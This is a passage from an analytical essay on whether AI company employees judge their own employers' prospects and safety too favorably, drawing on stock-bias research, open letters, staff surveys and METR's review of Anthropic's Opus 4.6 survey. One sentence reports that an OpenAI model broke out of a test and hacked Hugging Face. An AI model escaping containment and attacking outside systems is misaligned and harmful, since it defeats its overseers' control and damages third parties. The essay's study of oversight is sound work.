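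This makes Anthropic's employees hard to compare with the 401(k) savers in most of the research, who usually chose how much of their own pay to put into employer stock. Anthropic's staff received their stock as pay, and its value then soared. Someone granted options on 100,000 shares at the 2024 average exercise price of $1.30 had gained about $8.2 million at the offer price without buying a share. Support staff received equity as well as researchers. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative assistant with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and equity as a major part of the pay.

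AI company employees may be more optimistic than outsiders because, as at other startups, optimists were more likely to join. But a recruit could also have accepted the job for its salary or its research.

The contrast between the two companies' tender offers also doesn't show that Anthropic's staff have more faith in their employer than OpenAI's do. OpenAI is about twice as old, so more of its employees had been waiting years to sell. The offers also came six months apart, at prices that employees deciding whether to sell may have seen very differently.

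Rao's sale is a small piece of evidence about whether employees keep their shares because of private information. A chief financial officer knows as much about the company's finances as anyone, yet he sold at $90 to $92 less than a week before the stock passed $120, so he evidently wasn't waiting for that rise. He might have needed the money for tax or wanted to diversify, and the price may have risen for reasons unrelated to the company's finances. One sale can't show whether thousands of other employees kept their shares because they knew something, but it shows that a well-informed insider with most of his stake still in the company may want to own less of it.

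## What the evidence predicts about AI company employees' judgments of their own company

The stock that AI company employees hold doesn't show what they think of their company. Their opinions matter to outsiders because some of them help decide whether a new AI model is safe to release, and many speak publicly about where the technology is heading. Research on other workers suggests four mistakes that AI company employees might make in judging their company.

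### Four predictions

In many 401(k) plans, workers bought more of their employer's stock after it had risen. If AI company employees extrapolate from past growth in the same way, they should overestimate how fast their company's revenue and its models' abilities will grow. This prediction would be wrong if their forecasts for specific dates turned out to be about right on average, or too low.

People who work with AI may not extrapolate too far from recent growth. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, people estimated how much AI tools increased the value of their work. The median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Continued growth at the past year's rate would have produced about 3.1 times. But respondents were forecasting their own work rather than an employer's success, and they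 estimated the 2025 figure from memory.

Some employees think their predictions of AI progress have been too cautious. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies signed an open letter about controlling the speed of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the signatures and comments. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, commented that progress kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions." Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving much faster than he had expected a year earlier. But employees who were disappointed by AI's progress would have had less reason to sign, so these comments can't show what employees' forecasts are usually like.

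Familiarity makes some workers think their employer's stock is safer than a diversified fund. At an AI company, familiarity might lead staff to consider too narrow a range of outcomes. An employee might be 80% sure that next year's revenue will be between $90 billion and $110 billion, when the company's record justifies a range twice as wide. This claim about staff would be wrong if about 80% of results fell within employees' 80% ranges.

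An anonymous Anthropic employee said that people inside AI companies debate whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four." That is a narrow range for something that has never happened. Michael Tontchev of Meta gave a wider range, expecting superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people at an AI lab who put the risk of extinction at 10% may just mean that they are enormously uncertain. Employees could therefore be overconfident about their company but not about the technology.

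If loyalty affects employees' judgment, they should rate their own company's conduct and safety above its rivals'. If the staff of five companies each rank their own first, at most one group can be right. The prediction would fail if employees rated their company no higher than rivals' staff and independent reviewers rated it.

Inertia should lead employees to keep judgments they formed years ago. Someone who decided in 2023 that her company was careful would still think so in 2026, despite news that had changed outsiders' minds. The prediction would be wrong if employees changed their opinions as quickly and as much as outsiders after the same news.

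This is the weakest of the four predictions, because inertia in retirement accounts is mostly a failure to act. A worker can lose faith in her employer's stock and still not get around to selling it. AI company employees also see new evidence about their products nearly every day. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vie McCoy, who works at OpenAI, then wrote that recent events showed that alignment, meaning getting AI systems to behave as intended, needed more work than staff had thought. thezvi collected her statement, along with others, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

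### Why AI employees may differ from other workers

The research on employer stock is about savings and share returns, not harm to the public. An employee can correctly predict that her company's stock will double but wrongly believe that its next model is safe, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who own no stock. If extrapolation leads employees to expect AI to improve faster than it does, they may overestimate the danger as well as the company's profits.

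AI companies also attract people with unusual beliefs about AI. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because the technology could go very well or very badly for humanity. People like him were worried about AI before they took the job, and they may have picked the employer they trusted most, in which case working there didn't cause their good opinion of it.

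Employees may also know more than outsiders. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that Claude does more of the company's work every month, including designing experiments. An outsider who considers him too excited about AI may not have seen the same evidence. But employees' knowledge is mostly about their own company, and they may know no more than a journalist does about a rival's safety work.

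Employees who fear AI may still think highly of their employer. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if her company builds the most powerful AI first and at 20% if a rival does. She could reasonably stay in her job while warning the public about AI. If outsiders put the chance at 15% in both cases, she is no more optimistic about AI than they are, but she thinks far better of her company. Survey questions about only the danger of AI would not measure this difference in how they see the company.

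Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. That same week, Axios reported his view that if people build superintelligence without better alignment methods, humanity will permanently lose control of it. His decision to join could reflect a belief that OpenAI is safer than its rivals or a belief that it needs supervision.

### Comparing industry and academic experts

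Surveys have found that AI experts in industry trust companies more than academic experts do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey, conducted from August to October 2024, of people living in the United States who had presented work at AI conferences. The table shows their answers.

| Opinion | University experts | Company experts | Gap |
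|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 21 points |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | 8 points |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 55% | 63% | 8 points |

The gap in confidence in companies is more than twice as large as the others, as the loyalty prediction would lead us to expect. If company experts were just more cheerful, or more enthusiastic about AI, the three gaps should be about the same size. But people who distrust companies may prefer to work at universities, and company experts may know about safety work that academics never see. The company experts also worked at all kinds of businesses, and Pew asked about US companies in general, including the respondents' competitors. An expert who trusts only her own employer might well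 have said she had little confidence in companies.

Other surveys have found little difference between industry and academia in what experts expect from the technology. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, and the proportion was about the same in both groups. The other 97% may also have worried about it, but less than about something else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between industry professionals and other experts on a panel that makes monthly forecasts about AI. Leaders of AI companies, however, have predicted faster progress than the panel's median expert. Their public predictions are also addressed to investors and recruits, so they are poor evidence of what their staff believe.

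None of these surveys asked AI company staff to rate their own employer or asked outsiders to rate the same company, so they can't show whether employees judge their own company too favorably.

### Staff surveys in Anthropic's safety decisions

In 2025, Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, included surveys in which staff judged Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2026 survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is especially useful because METR examined it in detail.

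Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, because if AI could automate AI research, models might improve faster than people could make them safe. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out that it could do the job, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

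Eleven employees chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Anthropic contacted the other five, who had answered differently, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%, and one never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR expected the company to correct this.

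METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the overall risk. If every employee had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen the lowest option, even though 40% is a large risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting employees enter any percentage.

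The follow-up could have biased the result even if nobody put pressure on the five employees, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other eleven had misread the question and would otherwise have given a higher probability, Anthropic wouldn't have found out. METR saw no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

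The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees first read that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in ASL-4," a level at which Anthropic requires stricter safeguards. The key question came under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months."

Loyalty could have affected the answers in either direction. An employee who wanted the company to release the model without delay had a reason to say the model couldn't replace a researcher, while one proud of the model might have exaggerated what it could do. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early that year, but afterward thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR's own staff, who know about such results, gave the lowest estimates of any group in its 2026 survey.

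METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a dangerous field. The employees' judgment therefore seems to have been right, but this doesn't show that they were better informed than outsiders, since many outsiders would have made the same prediction.

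Anthropic surveyed far more people, 132 engineers and researchers, for a study of how its staff use Claude. A sample that size would make it easier to see whether people who had built a model rated it differently from colleagues who had only used it.

### What employees criticize in public

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn," six of them anonymously. It asked companies to stop using agreements that prevented staff from criticizing them over risks. The signers, complaining partly about their own employers, wrote that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues," according to The Hill. If such agreements kept employees quiet, the public record from those years would understate how much they disagreed with their companies.

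The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier," had far more signers and was much less critical of companies. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous, and Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1,200. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development, warning that AI's abilities might grow faster than people could understand or control. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or accuse any company of misconduct, and they explained that competition keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone.

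Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. An employee could therefore sign out of loyalty. The signers also disagreed with each other, as The Decoder notes, and some were less alarmed than others. At Anthropic, Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than humans "insane and suicidal."

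Of the 70 signers who left public comments, only one, Swante Scholz of Google, plainly faulted his own employer. He worried that Google was contributing to a race that made catastrophic risks from AI much more likely. Others criticized the whole industry. Jon Wolverton, also of Google, thought competition was forcing all the AI labs to minimize their work on catastrophic risks.

This fits the loyalty prediction, because blaming competition is easier than blaming one's own managers, but it is weak evidence. Employees who signed by name had good reason not to attack their employer, and the letter was about a problem that no company could solve alone. The five anonymous comments didn't single out the writers' employers either, but five are too few to rule out fear as the reason. Someone who believes that every company is in the same trap may also think, without contradiction, that hers behaves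 no better than the rest.

Andrew Trask, whose count thezvi quotes, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The Anthropic percentage is probably close, since the company had about 5,300 employees in September. The OpenAI percentage is doubtful. According to Financial Times figures reported by TechSpot, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees earlier in the year and planned to have roughly 8,000 by the end of it. If it had 8,000 in July, 4.4% of them had signed. The DeepMind percentage may be too high, because Trask also counted signers from other divisions of Google.

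These percentages don't measure how many employees agreed with the letter, because Trask counted signatures on the first day and the organizers seem to have concentrated on prominent people. Anthropic's higher share might mean that its staff worry more about AI, or that they felt safer signing because their chief executive had. Researchers could learn more by asking a random sample of staff the same question in private.

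Some critics think the people who signed "Pacing The Frontier" were advertising their products' power or hoping for rules that would protect their companies from competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He works at Google and can't speak for signers he doesn't know, but the signatures can be explained without a hidden motive. It is also hard to predict how a coordinated slowdown would affect signers' wealth. It could delay profits and lower the value of their shares, or it could protect the companies already in the lead.

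Other employees have publicly supported a competitor. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter urging their companies to stand with Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They wanted all three companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The letter counts against a simple version of the loyalty prediction, in which employees side with their own company against its rivals. But the signers asked their employers to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, so they may have thought their employers had behaved well up to that point.

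### Resignations that cost money

An employee risks little by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed. Giving up stock is a much larger sacrifice, so it is better evidence that he means what he says. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After a public outcry, OpenAI said that it would not take back vested equity. Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee, resigned in September 2026 before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported.

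Giving up money to resign shows that an employee's objections are sincere, but they may still be wrong. It also doesn't necessarily show that he thinks his employer is worse than others, since he may object to anyone building the technology. The money matters less to someone who already has enough, or who believes a catastrophe could soon make it worthless.

Resignations can also leave a staff that is more optimistic on average about safety, as they can about a company's prospects. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 put the chance of disaster at 50% and 900 put it at 5%. The average is 9.5%. If half of the more worried group leaves, the average falls to about 7.4%, although nobody has changed their mind. The company might mistake the drop for progress on safety.

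Researchers could test whether employee departures predict safety problems, as they seem to predict share returns, by recording when safety researchers and engineers left each company and checking whether unusually many left before serious incidents. They would also need to find out where people went, because a researcher's move to a better-paid job at a rival is little evidence of danger.

### How to separate bias, selection and information

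To find out why employees think well of their company, researchers could survey the same people repeatedly, from before they join until after they leave, as proposed earlier for stock forecasts. They could start with people who apply to several AI companies, including those who turn down an offer or don't get one. Each person would make the same forecasts for every company, such as its revenue, the date of its next major model and whether it will report a serious security failure within a year. Academics and rivals' staff would answer the same questions.

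Suppose outsiders put the chance of a serious security failure at the average AI company at 40%. People about to join one put it at 30% for their future employer, and a year later the same people put it at 20%. Working there can't have caused the first 10 points of the gap, which existed before they joined. The other 10 points appeared afterward and could reflect either bias or what they had learned. Comparing the estimates with how often such failures actually occurred would help to tell which.

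| What researchers would see | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Recruits are more optimistic than outsiders before they join, and the gap stays the same afterward | Selection |
| Employees become more optimistic after joining, but failures happen as often as outsiders predicted | Bias |
| Employees' forecasts change after joining and become more accurate than outsiders' | Information |

All three could be true to some extent. Researchers would need about 36 yearly results to distinguish a real failure rate of 20% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence. With six companies, that would take six years, or longer if the same events tended to affect several companies at once. Asking more employees wouldn't shorten the wait, so it would be better to include many smaller questions, such as whether outside testers will find a given type of flaw in the next model.

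Researchers could test the role of information more quickly by showing internal safety documents to outsiders who had agreed to keep them confidential. If the outsiders' ratings moved most of the way toward the employees', the original gap would have been due mainly to information. METR's review was a small step toward such a test, because Anthropic gave METR unpublished details. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but thought the company's evidence for it was inadequate. Anthropic removed nothing from the review but had the power to block its publication, which a proper test should not allow.

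The experiment suggested earlier for two pump makers could test for loyalty at AI companies, with a safety incident in place of the faulty pump. The incident would have to be fictional or little known so that employees wouldn't recognize it.

None of these tests can check employees' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. If an employee puts the chance at 10% and no catastrophe happens, her estimate may still have been right, and if one does happen, it will be too late to use the result. Researchers could only check whether the same employees accurately forecast smaller failures, such as security breaches. Employees who forecast those well might still be wrong about a danger that nobody has seen before.
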